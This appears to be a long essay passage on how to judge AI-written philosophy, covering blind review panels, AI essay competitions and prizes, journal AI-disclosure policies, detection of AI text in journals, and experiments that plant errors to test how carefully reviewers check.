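Philosophers can develop a theory of personal identity, though they can't carry it out in this way. Organisers could give each AI or human position to a philosopher who doesn't know its source, and pay them to spend several weeks applying it to hard cases, answering objections and working out what else it commits them to. A second blind panel would then assess the results. If the AI's positions lost more support between the two panels than the human ones did, the first panel had probably been rewarding promise that those positions didn't fulfil. A philosopher's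 skill could also make a position look better or worse than it is, so organisers would need many pairs of positions and would have to assign the philosophers at random.

### A competition without human rivals

By October 2026, Weinberg could cite several attempts to test AI's ability to produce philosophical research, including a new study of its skills and the AI Philosophy Competition, organised by Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley. Entrants to the competition could submit up to three essays by 31 October, with results due at the end of January 2027. The essays had to be mainly AI-generated, although entrants could give the AI some guidance, and each came with a report on how the entrant had produced it. The judges include the philosophers David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and Cian Dorr, and the winner will receive $3,000.

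The judges know that every entry is mainly the work of AI. This may not affect the ranking, since the best essay still wins if every rating drops by the same amount. It matters more for any general verdict on how good the essays are, because there are no human entries to compare them with. A judge might call an essay publishable, but other judges could reasonably wonder whether that judge would hold an anonymous philosopher's essay to a higher standard.

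The competition can show how good AI essays get when motivated people choose the models, write the instructions and select the results. An entrant might generate 500 essays and submit the best three, so a brilliant winner could come from a model that usually writes badly. The reports on methods should help if entrants disclose how many essays they discarded.

*A Request from an AI* (Weinberg 2026) describes a related complaint from an AI agent called Clips, which had written an essay but had no human custodian. Clips objected by email that each entry to the competition needed a custodian with a real name and email address, so the results would show only "what an AI does when a human vouches". Weinberg wondered whether the email was a prank and found the objection unclear. A custodian who chooses which essays to submit does affect what the competition measures, but requiring a name on the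 form seems harmless, since the organisers don't treat the custodian as the author.

Winning a prize will not show that an essay's position is correct. Excellent essays for and against free will could finish first and second, and at least one would have a false conclusion. The organisers say they aim to gauge AI's philosophical capabilities, which judges can do without agreeing with the essays. To turn the contest into a blinded comparison, the organisers would need to mix in new essays by good human philosophers and tell the judges only that the authors varied.

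### Whether blinding hides useful evidence

Some philosophers think readers ought to know the source. In July 2026 Eric Schwitzgebel, one of the researchers behind the Dennett experiment, argued that human authorship is "evidence about evidence". An article gives evidence for a view, and an expert's authorship is evidence that the article deserves attention. Schwitzgebel thinks this would hold even if an AI had produced the same words. He agrees that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it, but readers have too little time and expertise to check everything.

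Schwitzgebel gives two further reasons, as Daily Nous reports. An expert's choice of words reflects sensitivities the expert may not be aware of. And approving an AI's draft is much more passive than writing one, so a philosopher who signs an AI's text has put less judgment into it than readers would expect from its polish. He concludes that journals should reject AI-written submissions, though he doesn't oppose every use of AI in writing.

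The replies concerned how much authorship still matters once other experts have examined the work. Dale Miller argued that publication in a leading journal such as *Ethics* is such strong evidence of a paper's quality that it matters less whether the author is human. A commenter called Grumpy Logician disagreed, because even top journals publish papers of very different quality and the author has usually thought hardest about the topic. Miller replied that this is a reason to favour philosophers one already respects, but hardly a reason to favour an unknown human over an AI.

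A hypothetical example suggests that both had a point. In it, 30% of human-written papers and 10% of AI-written papers are sound, and a journal accepts 60% of sound papers and 2% of unsound ones, whoever wrote them.

| | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a submitted paper is sound | 30% | 10% |
| Probability that an accepted paper is sound | 93% | 77% |

Authorship still matters after acceptance, as Grumpy Logician says, but a reader who ignored it at that point would lose much less. Another commenter, Marketeer, asked why publication should be weaker evidence if an AI wrote the paper. One answer is that AI papers may fool referees more easily. If referees accepted 10% of unsound AI papers instead of 2%, an accepted AI paper would have only a 40% chance of being sound. Schwitzgebel's argument gives readers a reason to worry about this, but doesn't show that it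 happens.

Patrick Lin's more practical reason for avoiding AI-written work is that AI lets people produce arguments faster than anyone can answer them. Ignoring such work is a crude way to save time, but it may be sensible for someone with a hundred unread papers. Kenny Easwaran added an example from mathematics. Someone at OpenAI told him of generating about 1,000 papers in a few weeks. Several dozen appeared to prove results people cared about, but only about ten were worth reading, so a correct paper can still be a poor use of a reader's time.

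Schwitzgebel's case is strongest when someone is deciding what to read. If 30% of one pile and 10% of another are sound, a philosopher with time for 20 papers should expect six sound ones from the first pile or two from the second. The case applies less to a panel, which has already decided what to read. If the panel's verdict is blind, readers can add what they know about the source without counting it twice, as they can with famous authors.

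No assessor checks everything in a paper. An assessor may follow the main argument closely but trust the author's summary of Kant. How much to trust that summary depends partly on who wrote it, so an assessor who doesn't know the source lacks useful information. The assessor could list the claims they took on trust, and someone who knows the source could then decide how much to doubt them. Authorship would then inform the treatment of those claims without influencing the assessment of the argument.

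Knowing the source can also change how much effort people put into reading. Meme, a commenter, described struggling with difficult passages by the AI model Claude without any confidence that they made sense. Meme had always assumed that the effort would be worthwhile with human authors. That assumption can lead readers to find a good argument in a badly written passage, or to supply one that the author never had. Blinding should at least make readers equally patient with AI and human text, if they can't guess which is which.

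Schwitzgebel's point about word choice counts against normalising style, though. If an expert's phrasing carries information, rewriting every essay in the same plain prose may lose some of it and make human essays look worse than they are. This is another reason to have separate assessors read the original versions.

### What blinding leaves in place

Readers who don't know who produced a text can still be persuaded by its presentation. In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026), two senior academics rated a sample of social-science theories and an AI evaluator rated the full set, all without knowing who had produced them. All three rated the AI's theories well above the humans'. The human and AI ratings had a correlation of 0.82, which could mean that both recognised the same good theories or that both liked the same kind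 of writing. Hiding the source doesn't show which explanation is correct.

Blinding also does not remove assumptions that the AI and its assessors absorbed from the same literature. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) suggests that safety training might worsen this problem by making AI models less able to question widely accepted ideas.

Blinding also doesn't make assessors check more carefully. The same paper describes how Claude Opus 4 reached a wrong verdict on a critique of a philosophical argument after little reasoning. Giving models worked examples encouraged more thorough reasoning and prevented some of these mistakes. A hurried philosopher can make the same kind of mistake about an anonymous essay, and might benefit from similar examples. Blinding may even lead assessors to check less, if knowing that an AI wrote the text would have made them suspicious.

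Finally, blinding can't hide the source of a position that assessors already associate with an AI. If a leading model's new theory of consciousness has been in the news for a month, philosophers will recognise it even in a rewritten essay. Organisers can ask assessors whether they have met the position before and separately analyse the assessments of those who have. But these are likely to be the specialists who follow the debate most closely, so excluding them would lower the panel's expertise. If organisers changed the position slightly to disguise it, the panel would be assessing a different position. It is easier to hold the blind assessment before the developer announces the position.

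## Journal disclosure rules and blind review

Researchers who run a blind assessment can choose when to reveal who wrote the texts. Journal editors have less freedom, because many journals require authors to declare how they used AI. Referees who see the declaration no longer judge the paper blind, but an editor who withholds it deprives them of information that some philosophers think they are owed.

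Schwitzgebel wants readers to have this information because expert human authorship is evidence that a paper deserves attention. Kaufman (2026), in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, has a different reason, which is that philosophy is closer to literature than to science, and a philosopher's work expresses a personal history, outlook and voice as much as it describes its subject. On this view, referees who don't know where the ideas came from miss part of the work.

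Kaufman also argues that philosophers have disagreed about every significant question for millennia and will never accumulate agreed truths. Anyone who accepts this has little reason to ask a panel whether an AI's position is correct, so the argument is a stronger objection to validation than to blinding. One commenter replied that philosophers once debated whether matter is made of atoms and whether living things need a designer, and that progress on such questions has since been irreversible. If a question has an answer, the proposer's voice doesn't affect whether that answer is right.

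### The *Philosophy & Public Affairs* experiment

In August 2026, the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article that Claude had mostly written. The only listed author is Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein compares his role to that of a heavy-handed supervisor writing with a PhD student. He supplied the thesis, focused the topic, developed some of the arguments, edited some of the prose, corrected some errors and approved the drafts, and Claude did the rest. Because the thesis came from Goldstein, even a favourable verdict on the article would be weak evidence that an AI can find a correct position by itself.

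The editors knew about Claude's role before publication. Readers could learn of it from the acknowledgements, but the journal prints these at the end of an article, so someone might finish the argument before finding out. According to Linacre (2026), in *Philosophically speaking*, the journal's editor said it was reasonable to ask whether such cases need more prominent disclosure, and hoped that the comments on Goldstein's post would help answer the question.

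The editors knew about Claude, but the referees may not have, and the value of the referees' recommendations depends on whether they did. If they recommended the article before learning about Claude, they were judging it as they would any other submission. If they knew from the start, some may have been stricter than usual, and others may have wanted to see what would happen. Linacre reports that the editors published the article partly to start a debate about what scholarship is, so its publication is weaker evidence of its quality than an ordinary acceptance would be.

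Goldstein's post appeared on 13 August, and by 24 August the journal had ended the experiment and decided to prohibit AI-authored content. Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* reports the reasons that Seth Lazar, an associate editor, shared on X. Journals spread new knowledge, and they identify and credential talented researchers. The journal gave priority to credentialing because there are few other ways to do it, while there are many other ways to spread knowledge.

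Goldstein said he aimed to discover "new, important truths", and he thinks that using AI well produces more of them. He and the journal could both be right, because an article can be true and important while revealing little about the talent of the person who submitted it. The ban therefore doesn't imply that the article is bad, and if the journal publishes no AI-written work in the future, that won't be evidence that AI writes bad philosophy.

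In their draft paper *Publishing Robots*, Eva, Hadsell and Huitt had already rejected the journal's ordering of these functions, arguing that journals exist mainly to spread excellent philosophy. They imagine Bob, who writes a brilliant paper in his sleep and discloses this in his cover letter. The referees and editors accept the paper before reading the letter. Eva and colleagues expect most people to agree that the journal should still publish it, even though Bob may be a terrible philosopher when awake. They think that if his publications mislead a hiring committee, that is the committee's problem.

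Bob could still post his paper online, as the journal might point out. That would make the paper available but wouldn't provide the expert assessment that validation needs. Without journal review, there is one fewer way to find out whether philosophers would endorse openly AI-written arguments.

### What *Ethics* asks of authors and referees

The journal *Ethics* requires authors who include text, images or other content from an AI to disclose which tools they used and how, but it does not ban such content completely. Its rules, set out in Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy* in December 2025, exclude AI as an author or co-author because AI cannot take responsibility for what it asserts. Authors who present an AI's sentences, or its list of objections, as their own commit plagiarism under the policy. People who break the rules may be banned from submitting to the journal or reviewing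 for it.

If an objection has no identifiable human source, the policy suggests a note in which the author reports first becoming aware of it through ChatGPT. If that note stays in the manuscript, referees learn where the objection came from while judging its quality. The guidelines contain no rule on whether editors should remove such notes before review.

The editors of *Ethics* value authors' own ideas and may consider other content "less desirable and publishable", other things being equal. This is a reasonable preference for a journal that wants to reward originality. But it means that *Ethics* could reject a sound argument partly because it came from an AI, so a rejection would be weaker evidence against the argument.

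In Daily Nous' *Editor of Ethics Floats AI-Use Guidelines*, Douglas Portmore, the editor-in-chief, proposed putting AI text in quotation marks and acknowledging AI even when it only edited the prose. In later comments on the final policy, Portmore compared editing with ChatGPT to using a thesaurus or a copy-editor, and saw no dishonesty in leaving it unacknowledged. But when the philosopher Kenny Easwaran described having Claude write the code for a paper's diagrams, Portmore thought the author should disclose it. An author could therefore have to declare AI-written code for a diagram but not AI editing of every sentence in the paper.

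Referees must give an independent assessment based solely on their own reading, and may not rely on an AI's summary or use an AI to generate any part of the report. If referees comply, these rules help validation by preventing several assessors from consulting the same chatbot and missing the same flaw. Fritz Allhoff objected that a chatbot could improve a report by telling the referee about relevant papers the author had overlooked. Portmore replied that the concern there is confidentiality, so a referee might do this with a tool that keeps the manuscript private. A panel would only need to record such searches separately, so that organisers know which objections the referee found unaided.

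### Other journals' rules

Loi (2025), in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy*, finds near-unanimous agreement among publishers that AI can't be an author and that authors must disclose substantial help from it. Loi cites the Committee on Publication Ethics, whose criteria many publishers follow, as well as Elsevier, the Association for Computing Machinery and the *Science* journals. The disclosure usually goes in the methods section or the acknowledgements.

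Whether the disclosure goes in the methods section or the acknowledgements can determine whether referees see it. Referees normally read the methods section, though philosophy papers rarely have one. Authors usually remove acknowledgements from an anonymised manuscript, so a rule that puts the disclosure there can hide it from referees even if no one intended that.

Journals differ in how much AI use they allow. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics Journal's *AI policy added to KIEJ submission guidelines* requires authors to confirm that generative AI contributed nothing to the content, style or citations. The journal reserves the right to retract an article publicly if that proves false. The Open Library of Humanities only asks authors to declare substantial, known uses of AI that form part of the research (Everett, 2026, *New Artificial Intelligence Policy released by OLH*).

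Rules also change quickly. In April 2026, the American Journal of Political Science told authors in its *Update to the AJPS AI Policy for Authors* (2026) to avoid drafting a manuscript, or substantial parts of it, with AI. It also asked who had checked any AI-generated content. By August the journal had revised its policy again, after months of discussion with other editors and its publisher. In the *Revised AJPS Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy for Authors and Reviewers* (2026), it predicts that AI's abilities and the norms for using it will keep changing. Acceptances from different years may therefore reflect different rules about AI as well as differences in quality.

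After 25 years as an editor of *Bioethics*, Schuklenk (2026) takes the more radical view, in *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, that editors should stop looking for AI authors. Ending the search would remove one reason for referees to think about who or what wrote a paper. It wouldn't reduce the number of submissions, which Schuklenk says is rising exponentially because AI makes drafting so much faster.

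### Two proposals for openly AI-written work

Eva and colleagues propose a "sponsorship model" for journals willing to publish work by AI. Suppose two logicians, Laura and Bill, ask an AI to survey a large literature in an original way. They check the manuscript and its citations as carefully as they would their own. If they think the paper is excellent, they submit it openly as AI work and vouch for it. The paper then goes through normal review. If it is published, the byline might name the AI "via Laura and Bill".

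To avoid getting too many submissions, a journal could cap the number of AI papers it reviews each year, require three sponsors for each paper, or let each philosopher sponsor only one a year. It could also bar sponsors from submitting their own work to the journal for a year, in which case philosophers would probably sponsor only very good papers.

Sponsors select which AI papers to submit, and their approval shouldn't count as a second verdict from the panel. Suppose 10% of AI papers are sound, and sponsors submit 60% of the sound ones and 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 papers, they submit 60 sound ones and 45 unsound ones, which raises the share of sound papers from 10% to 57%. This selection doesn't make referees better at judging the papers they receive. They might even judge them less accurately, if the unsound papers that get past a careful sponsor are the ones whose flaws are hardest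 to see.

The editors know from the start that a sponsored paper is AI work, but they could remove the names of both the AI and the sponsors before sending it to referees. Eva and colleagues want journals to assess work mainly on its excellence rather than its authorship, which would be easier for referees who don't know who produced it.

By contrast, Loi proposes a new journal, or a separate track in an existing one, where authors would document their AI use in full, with prompts, conversation logs and records of changes. Both reviewers and readers would get this material. Reviewers would also run a reproduction test to see whether the author's prompts contain enough intellectual content to generate the arguments the author claims. Loi used AI extensively to write the article making this proposal, and supplied the same kind of documentation for it.

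The test would help establish how much of an argument came from the human, for which the other rules rely on the author's word. It wouldn't establish whether the argument is sound, since a bad argument may be reproducible. The logs would also reveal the argument's source to any reviewer who read them. A journal that wanted both the test and source-blind review could give the logs to one reviewer and only the finished paper to another.

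| Rule or proposal | Who learns about the AI use, and when | Consequence for the author |
|---|---|---|
| *Ethics* | Editors at submission; referees too if the note stays in the manuscript | AI's ideas may count against the paper; concealment may lead to a ban |
| *Kennedy Institute of Ethics Journal* | Nobody, if authors comply, because they must confirm that they used none | Public retraction is possible if the confirmation was false |
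| Sponsorship model | Editors at submission; referees only if the editors tell them | A human must vouch for the paper, and limits apply |
| Loi's journal | Reviewers during review and readers afterwards, with full logs | Reviewers test the account; the paper earns no conventional career credit |

### Why authors may not disclose

Loi's journal would stay outside the systems that universities use for hiring and promotion, because Loi thinks those systems reward hiding AI use. A disclosure stays attached to a paper permanently, and referees may dismiss the paper as "AI slop". Authors have more to lose when a paper seems important, so Loi expects them to underreport AI use most in their most important work.

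Authors can understate an AI's role without lying. One who developed an argument in conversation with a chatbot and then rewrote every sentence may think of the conversation as mere preparation. Another may feel that the AI's role was small because accepting its first draft unchanged would have been much worse. A third can write that AI tools "were consulted during drafting", which is true whether the tool supplied a synonym or the main argument. Loi offers these as plausible mechanisms and doesn't measure how common they are.

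Showing referees the declarations puts honest authors at a disadvantage. Suppose 20 submissions rely heavily on AI but only five authors admit it. Referees who distrust labelled texts will judge those five more harshly and assume the other 15 were written by humans. Editors can prevent this during review by withholding the declarations from referees, though authors may still worry about how readers will react after publication.

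Software can roughly estimate how much AI text journals publish, whether or not authors disclose it. Noichl explains the method behind the 12% estimate for 2026 in Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026). MELD, the open-source detector he used, scores each small piece of a text by its similarity to human and AI writing. Because ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, Noichl used papers from 2021 and 2022 to set the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. At the same false-positive rate, MELD detected 99.7% of the AI writing in its developers' own test texts.

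Those rates may not hold for philosophy papers in 2026. Human authors may have picked up phrases from the AI text they read, which would increase the false positives. Newer models may also be harder to detect, and Noichl suspects that MELD is weaker than the best commercial detector on the latest ones. If the detector flags 12% of papers, the true share depends heavily on both rates:

| Human papers wrongly flagged | AI-assisted papers caught | True share of AI-assisted papers |
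|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.7% | 11% |
| 4% | 99.7% | 8% |
| 1% | 50% | 22% |

Even in the first row, humans wrote about 7% of the flagged papers. That error rate is tolerable for a field-wide estimate, which is what Noichl wanted, but not for accusing individual authors.

Noichl looked for any text that an AI had written or revised, including through translation and polishing, which some journals allow without acknowledgement. Some authors may also have disclosed their AI use, so the estimate isn't a count of rule-breakers either. It would probably miss a philosopher who took a whole argument from a chatbot but wrote it up personally, although that case matters more for validation.

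### When referees suspect an AI

Referees who don't see a declaration may still guess that a paper was written with AI. Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* advises them to stop work, because the suspicion may unfairly lower their opinion of the paper. It says they should send the editor a few suspicious passages, remembering that they may be wrong or that the author may have disclosed a permitted use. It also advises against running the manuscript through a detector, which could breach confidentiality and give an unreliable answer.

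The editor can't always settle whether AI wrote a submission. The post quotes a philosopher who was completely convinced after about 20 minutes that AI had written most of one. The editor wasn't convinced, so the philosopher had to write comments for an "author" who might not exist, and recommended rejection. An editor who knows that a submission used AI in a permitted way faces a worse problem, because confirming a referee's suspicion reveals the source, and refusing to comment may look like confirmation.

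Suspicion can also harm people who didn't use AI. Suppose 12 of 100 papers contain AI text, and referees suspect 60% of those and 10% of the rest. They will suspect about seven papers with AI text and nine without, so most of the suspected papers are human work. Banning AI doesn't avoid this, since referees may then look even harder for violations.

Some editors and referees report that the same qualities make them suspect AI use and think poorly of a paper. Daniel Greco said in the comments that the papers he suspects go on for pages saying very little, so he can recommend rejection without mentioning AI. Easwaran, who also edits, had suspected about a dozen submissions and thought only one was promising enough to send to a referee. In some cases the author seemed to be working in an unfamiliar language or discipline and relying on AI to get the conventions right.

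These reports are good evidence that many bad papers read like AI writing, but much weaker evidence that AI-written papers are bad, because editors may not suspect the good ones. If editors recognise only the clumsy AI papers, they will think all AI papers are clumsy, even if they have accepted many good ones.

A referee may be able to find out who wrote a paper by asking a chatbot, even if the author is human. Weinberg (2026), in *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia*, reports that leading models can often identify a person from a single text they wrote. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, also named the reviewer of 56% of private peer reviews, so referees' own anonymity is at risk. A philosopher who would dismiss an argument by a famous company's AI as hopeless in an anonymous report may be more polite if the company can work out who wrote the report.

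### The two Sanders prizes

The Marc Sanders Foundation, which runs several philosophy competitions, has designed one in which the text should carry no sign of AI. *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027* (Weinberg, 2026) announced on 4 December that the foundation will offer two $20,000 prizes in the philosophy of mind. The traditional prize forbids AI assistance, while a one-time pilot prize permits but doesn't require it. Both have a deadline at the end of February, and the journal *Analytic Philosophy* will publish the winning essays.

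Entrants for the pilot prize must remove anything from their essays that would reveal who they are, whether AI helped them or which model they used. Under an honour system, they must also disclose their AI use and prompt history in full, presumably to the administrators, since the essay can't reveal it. AI assistance includes any contribution to an argument, distinction, objection or piece of evidence, as well as significant help with the writing. Fixing typos, grammar and citation formats doesn't count. Authors decide for themselves whether their paper counts as AI-assisted.

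This should work fairly well within the pilot competition. Because AI is optional, judges can't assume any particular essay used it, and an unaided essay competes on equal terms. Judges will still have suspicions and may notice a style they associate with a particular model.

Comparing the two competitions is harder, and Weinberg thinks this is one of the aims. Judges who know which competition an essay belongs to know a lot about its source. Suppose each competition receives 100 essays, and entrants use AI for 80 of the pilot essays and, against the rules, for five of the traditional ones. A judge who guesses "AI" for every pilot essay and "human" for every traditional one will label as AI 80 of the 85 AI-assisted essays (94%) and 20 of the 115 human ones (17%). The difference is 0.77 on a scale where 1 means no blinding at all.

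The administrators could avoid this by mixing the essays, removing the names of the competitions and having the same judges rate the whole pile. They could then separate the essays by competition to choose two winners. Judges would know that some essays had help from AI, but not which ones.

Even then, the two winners alone would be a poor basis for comparison. A larger competition tends to have a better winner. If essay quality followed the same bell curve in both, the best of 200 essays would on average be about half a standard deviation better than the best of 50. Entrants also choose their competition, and a philosopher with a strong unaided essay may enter the traditional one to prove they don't need AI. The full set of ratings would be more informative, especially with the prompt histories, which could show whether essays with more AI help scored higher.

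The design depends on entrants' honesty, with $20,000 at stake. Someone with an AI-assisted essay could enter it for the traditional prize if the competition there looked weaker. Removing the signs of AI from the pilot essays is meant to keep the judges blind, but an entrant could use the same skill to hide AI assistance.

### Telling referees after the verdict

A journal could satisfy both sides of the original conflict by giving referees the declaration after they have judged the paper. Bob's case roughly follows this order, since everyone accepts the paper before reading the cover letter.

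Authors would declare their AI use on a separate form, held by someone who takes no part in the decision. Referees would rate the argument, recommend acceptance or rejection, and guess the argument's source. They would then see the declaration and could revise their reports if they gave reasons. The journal would keep both versions. It would also need to keep the form from the handling editor, because editors reject many papers before any referee sees them and choose the referees for the rest.

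The first report would be a blind verdict. The second would let referees recheck anything they had taken on trust, which would partly address Schwitzgebel's concern.

The revisions would also give a rough measure of the label effect. Suppose 40 referees recommend accepting AI-assisted papers and 14 change their minds after reading the declaration. Some might have changed their minds anyway on a second look, so referees of unaided papers should also get a declaration and a chance to revise. If four of 40 such referees withdraw their support, learning about the AI use probably accounts for about ten of the 14 changes. The true effect could be larger, because people dislike appearing inconsistent.

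Referees should know about the procedure when they accept the invitation. Some will refuse to review work that may be by an AI, and it would be unfair to trick them into it. But if most of the refusals come from AI's critics, the remaining referees will be friendlier to AI than the profession as a whole, so the journal should report how many declined and why.

A single journal would take a long time to learn much. If it sends 100 papers a year to two referees each, and 12% of the papers are AI-assisted, it will collect only 24 reports a year on AI-assisted work. Several journals could pool their results. Weinberg reports that the editors of *Ethics*, *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, *Mind* and other leading journals will attend a conference on a coordinated response to AI, funded by the Sanders Foundation, at New York University in April 2027. They could discuss pooling there. Easwaran doubts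 that the whole profession can or should coordinate, and would prefer groups within it to try a useful variety of responses. That variety would suit a trial, since journals with different disclosure rules could compare their results.

Referees would also need to judge whether the argument is sound separately from whether the journal should publish it, both before and after the disclosure. After learning that Claude wrote a paper, a referee who shares the view of *Philosophy & Public Affairs* about credentials could consistently withdraw the recommendation to publish and leave the rating of the argument unchanged. A form that offered only "accept" or "reject" would record this as a lost endorsement.

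## Testing whether reviewers verify

A referee can sincerely rate an argument as sound, both before and after learning who wrote it, even if they would have missed a flaw had there been one. Premise 4 of the argument for validation is that philosophers would usually have rejected the position had it been wrong. Organisers can test this by inserting a flaw into a text and counting how many readers find it. Medical researchers have tested peer reviewers this way since the 1990s.

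### Errors planted in medical papers

In 1998 William Baxt and colleagues reported sending a made-up study of a migraine treatment to the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal. The study contained ten major errors, and the 203 reviewers who replied found about a third of them on average. Those who recommended rejection found 39%, those who wanted revisions found 30%, and the 15 who recommended acceptance found 17%. About two-thirds of the reviewers didn't notice that the results didn't support the conclusions.

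Fiona Godlee and colleagues tested blinding in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998). They took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed that average. But reviewers who didn't know the names had about half the odds of recommending rejection, an imprecise estimate. Blinding seems to have made reviewers less strict without changing how much they noticed.

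In one trial, training helped reviewers find slightly more errors, at least in the short term. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three published papers, then sent them to about 600 reviewers for the BMJ, a British medical journal. After the first paper, some reviewers attended a one-day workshop, some received a self-teaching package, and the rest had no training. On the second paper, the workshop group found an average of 2.96 of the nine major errors and the self-taught group 3.14, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. Six months later, the remaining advantage was not statistically significant. A meta-analysis, *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect of training on the quality of their reports,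 though the estimate was very uncertain.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that, across the whole BMJ trial, reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 major errors in the three papers. They most often found biased randomisation, meaning that patients were not assigned fairly to the groups being compared. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject.

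These counts may make reviewers look worse than they are. Two letters to *Times Higher Education* from Greenhalgh and Wells include an account by Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care who unknowingly took part in a BMJ test. She told the journal that the paper had a number of fatal flaws, listed three, and offered to look for more if the editors wanted them, but they never asked. In a count of errors, she would have scored three out of eight, but she would not have let the paper through. A test with one serious flaw per text avoids this problem, because a reviewer has no reason to stop before finding it.

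Reviewers can be lenient towards a fabricated study when it carries famous names or reports a welcome result. Gwendolyn Emerson and colleagues sent reviewers one of two versions of an invented trial, in which the treatment either worked or made no difference. Science News' *Journal bias* reports that each version contained five subtle planted errors. Reviewers found an average of 0.85 errors when the treatment made no difference and 0.41 when it worked, according to Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions*. They also scored the methods section higher in the positive version (8.24 against 7.53), although its wording was identical in both. Philosophers may similarly be quicker to find an invalid step in an argument against their own view than in an argument for it.

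### What an acceptance is worth

Suppose a reviewer finds the flaw in a bad argument with probability d, and rejects any argument in which they find one. When they find no flaw, they accept the argument with probability a, whether it is sound or not. They then accept sound arguments with probability a and flawed ones with probability a(1 − d). The likelihood ratio of an acceptance is

a / (a(1 − d)) = 1 / (1 − d)

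The reviewer's general strictness, a, cancels out. If two reviewers are equally good at finding flaws, acceptance by one who accepts 90% of the arguments that seem fine to them is as good evidence as acceptance by one who accepts only 20%.

| Chance of finding the flaw (d) | Likelihood ratio of acceptance | Probability that an accepted argument is sound, starting from 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
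| 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.38 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.68 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.90 |

The BMJ reviewers found a little under 30% of the major errors, which is close to the second row. If a reviewer has an independent 29% chance of noticing each of nine errors, they will miss all nine only about 5% of the time, so their acceptance of those particular papers would have been worth more than 1.4. They would miss a single error 71% of the time. Peer review can therefore be fairly good at stopping papers with many major errors but poor at stopping papers with only one. An argument from a capable AI is more likely to have only one.

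Finding an error isn't enough if the reviewer still accepts the paper. In the BMJ trial, 24% of the untrained reviewers did not recommend rejecting the second paper, although Schroter and colleagues thought it was bad enough to reject. So d should count only the flaws that a reviewer both finds and treats as fatal.

The formula also concerns arguments rather than positions, and a true position can have a bad argument. Suppose an AI's arguments are sound for 60% of its true positions. A reviewer with a d of 0.8 then accepts arguments for true positions at 68% of the rate at which they accept sound arguments, because they turn down most of the bad arguments for true positions. They accept arguments for false positions at 20% of that rate. The likelihood ratio for the position is 68/20, or 3.4, instead of 5. With a d of 0.3, it is less than 1.3.

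### Experts reading AI-written work

A planted-error test with AI-written text produced results much like those from the medical journals. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 doctors dealt with the errors inadequately. If that is the range across the four errors, only 25% to 35% of the doctors dealt adequately with any given error. Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

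The doctors were answering messages rather than refereeing, and they had reason to hurry. Mathematicians checking AI proofs are far more thorough. In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), about 30 specialists refereed 39 anonymised AI solutions to ten research problems. The problems' contributors had already solved them but not published the solutions. Two or three referees read each submission, and 17 passed, meaning that they needed at most minor corrections.

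The referees caught some mistakes that would have fooled outsiders. One submission treated a published theorem as holding everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", a weaker technical condition. The whole difficulty of the problem lay in that gap. Another submission deduced its result from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper. That theorem was essentially the result the submission was supposed to prove, and all three referees noticed that the earlier paper does not contain it.

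But First Proof can't supply a value for d. Nobody planted the errors, so nobody knows how many the referees missed. The same is true of the ten proofs that OpenAI announced on 1 August 2026. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of these proofs and found no confirmed error in a main result, but cautions that failing to find an error does not verify a proof. Some assessors had recalculated constants, others had looked mainly at the structure, and one thought parts of a proof were too compressed to check fully.

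Philosophers may also check less as the reading gets harder. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had people evaluate anonymised AI answers over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and failed to catch well-written wrong answers. The tasks and scoring changed between rounds, so density may not be the only cause, but a panel with ten long papers to read could also come to rely more on surface cues.

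### Why sound arguments belong in the test

If organisers send out only texts with planted errors, a reviewer who objects to everything will get a perfect score, even though their objections don't show which arguments are flawed. The test therefore needs sound arguments that look like the flawed ones as controls. In the invented figures below, a reviewer counts as accepting any argument they don't object to.

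| Type of reviewer | Objects to flawed arguments | Objects to sound arguments | Likelihood ratio of acceptance | Likelihood ratio of objection, against soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 10% | 4.5 | 8 |
| Lenient | 30% | 5% | 1.4 | 6 |
| Severe | 95% | 60% | 8 | 1.6 |
| Objects to nearly everything | 95% | 95% | 1 | 1 |

The last two reviewers catch the same share of flawed arguments, and only the control items can distinguish them. The lenient reviewer's rare objections and the severe reviewer's rare acceptances both deserve attention.

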